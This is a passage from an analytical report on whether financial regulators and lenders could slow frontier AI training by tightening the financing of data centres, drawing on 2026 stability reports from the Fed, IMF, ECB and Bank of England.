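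The cash argument held up over a few months for Alphabet and Microsoft. The next-dollar argument did better for Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds, and those companies supply a growing part of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Neither result is much evidence of what a regulator could do alone. The market raised borrowing costs by far more than the 0.35 points in the bank example, and Nebius still found a lender.

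### Seeing money without steering it

One objection to the 40 and 52 percent figures is that they include money that an authority can only observe. The SEC can require a company to describe a bond sale in detail, but it cannot refuse the sale because the company plans to train a dangerous model or build too many data centres. If only money that an authority can limit or forbid counts as reachable, at most 12 percent of the spending qualifies under Morgan Stanley's split, and probably much less.

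The objection is right about the SEC, but disclosure can still change what borrowers pay. Brill reports that investors now look more closely at how AI spending affects cash flow and debt, and cites the extra yield they demanded from Oracle. Investors also ask for faster repayment, finished buildings instead of construction sites, and stronger lease protections. Lenders can set terms on how a borrower uses its machines. Saturn's lenders, for example, tried to bar SpaceX from launching its chips into orbit. These terms protect the lender's money and aren't about safety, but they depend on information that disclosure rules help supply.

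Barr made a related argument in Milan, warning, by Lichtenberg's account, that opacity can make sell-offs worse because investors do not know where the risk lies. Better disclosure could therefore steady the boom without slowing it, since lenders who can see a risk may be willing to take it for a higher return. If regulators used disclosure to slow the boom, it would probably restrain mainly the weakest borrowers.

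Regulators' monitoring of banks can also affect the price of AI loans. The Federal Reserve estimates that the largest American bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. It could estimate this because it supervises the banks, and its annual stress test covers these exposures. The test calculates what each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps set the bank's capital requirement. If that recession included a collapse in demand for AI, banks with many such loans would need more capital and would charge more for new ones. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said in November that staff had begun to model AI scenarios, including one in which AI disappoints. Published accounts of his remarks do not report him saying that these scenarios would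 be used in the stress test.

The $1 trillion covers utilities that mostly serve homes and factories, and loans to technology companies for any purpose, so it is not a share of AI funding.

American policy has also moved the other way, toward looser rules. Since the 2008 crisis, whoever assembles a securitization has generally had to keep 5 percent of the risk. The SEC has exempted data-centre asset-backed securities from that requirement and from the usual disclosure rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in debtserious's newsletter, *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*. Securitization pays for only a few percent of data centres, so the exemption affects little of the total spending.

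### Where blocked borrowers could go

A stricter rule for one kind of lender may send borrowers to another. In 2013, American bank supervisors told banks to be wary of loans that would leave a company owing more than six times its yearly earnings. Non-bank lenders then took over much of this lending and funded part of it by borrowing from banks.

In autumn 2026, AI companies quickly turned from bonds to bank loans, leases and share sales. Switching adds little cost for a company with good tenants. Private lenders can charge 2 percentage points more than banks, which would cost the owner in the campus example about $130 million more a year, or 5 percent of the campus's income. An owner would rather pay that than leave the site empty.

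Blocked borrowers might turn to other lenders, which have a good deal of money. Infrastructure and property funds have $1 trillion uninvested, five times the shortfall that Brill expects at the hyperscalers in 2027, though much of that money will go elsewhere. The debtserious digest also cites a CNBC report that Nvidia and private credit firms want to mobilise $500 billion for hyperscalers and frontier developers. They have yet to raise that money, but it would help the companies that banks turn away. EconoTimes adds that chip designers can guarantee the resale value of the chips that secure a loan, which makes a weak borrower acceptable to a cautious lender.

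Foreign money is a smaller way around regulation, since sovereign funds' AI and digital investments in 2025 came to only a third of the 2027 shortfall. Foreign bond markets are more useful to the largest companies, which already sell many of their bonds in other currencies. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) covers their growing presence in the euro market. A rule that bound only American buyers would push more of the companies' borrowing to Europe and Asia.

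The best reply to the objection is that many unregulated lenders get money from regulated institutions. Banks lend to private credit funds and, as the BIS noted, to the vehicles that own data centres. The Fed found that life insurers are among the holders of the riskier debt, along with high-yield bond funds and business development companies. If supervisors required banks to hold more capital against loans to private credit funds, some of the substitutes for bank lending would become more expensive too. But the requirement would also raise the cost of the funds' loans to other borrowers, such as dentists and software companies, and it would not reach funds that borrow nothing from banks.

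Replacing one source of funding with another also takes time, and only so much can be replaced. Investors who already hold as much of a company's debt as their limits allow cannot buy more, and selling shares at a discount, as Oracle did, dilutes the existing owners. Companies could avoid much of the effect of a rule that covered only bank loans by raising money elsewhere. A rule that covered both banks and insurers across the United States, Europe and Japan would be harder to avoid, but governments have not agreed on one for AI lending.

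### What supervisors asked for in 2026

At the start of the year, the Federal Reserve's staff worried more about share prices than about technology companies' debt (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). By November, the Fed's twice-yearly stability report had a section on borrowing for data centres, which the previous five editions lacked. In a survey for the report, 87 percent of 23 market contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in the spring. Their concerns included cyberattacks as well as debt, so financing explains only part of the rise.

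The Fed concluded that the links among builders, public markets, private lenders and vehicles "necessitate close monitoring" (quoted in Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). The press accounts of the report mention no new reporting requirement for private lenders, even though the Fed says that private deals make total AI debt hard to measure. It estimated outstanding AI debt in public markets at more than $1.1 trillion.

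In April the IMF asked governments to close gaps in the data on non-bank lenders, share data across borders and strengthen oversight. It also wanted stress tests to cover non-banks where possible, and countries to finish adopting Basel III, the international bank capital standard written after the 2008 crisis. A section of the ECB's November review argues that rules for non-banks should be macroprudential, meaning that they should protect the system as a whole and not only each firm's customers, in order to protect market liquidity in times of stress. According to *Private Credit* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports on private credit by the FSB, IOSCO (the international body of securities regulators) and Britain's House of Lords raised concerns about leverage and opacity.

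If governments met all of these requests, supervisors would know much more about who lends to data-centre owners and who would bear the losses, but they still would not know how much of the money pays for frontier training. Only the developers have that information. A fund could report every loan to the owner of a campus, but the owner might not know whether its tenant was training a model there or answering customers' questions.

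None of these institutions claims a mandate over the pace of AI. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) lists minimising and containing systemic risks among the central bank's tasks, alongside monetary policy, bank safety and payments. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that its Financial Policy Committee identifies risks to the stability of the British financial system and acts to remove or reduce them. In November the committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that stress had become more likely to spread, though spillovers had so far been limited. The committee can direct British banks to hold more capital against commercial property and against lending to other financial firms. A data-centre loan could fall under either heading, but the committee would have to justify the step by the danger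 to banks.

Cornelia Holthausen, an ECB official, has come closest to addressing the pace of AI. Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) takes its headline from her views, but the concern it reports is the risk to financial stability. Among the authorities in the table, only CFIUS can consider what a technology can do as well as who might lose money on it, because its remit is national security, but it has power only over foreign investors.

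Supervisors charged with protecting financial stability also focus on the wrong borrowers for anyone who wants to slow frontier training. They worry most about companies that might not repay, such as neoclouds and data center developers without a tenant, and least about Alphabet, which could lose its whole investment in AI without bringing down a bank. The Fed noted in November that the largest firms might absorb the losses of weaker ones in a downturn, which would protect the financial system. That gives supervisors a reason to leave the largest firms' spending alone.
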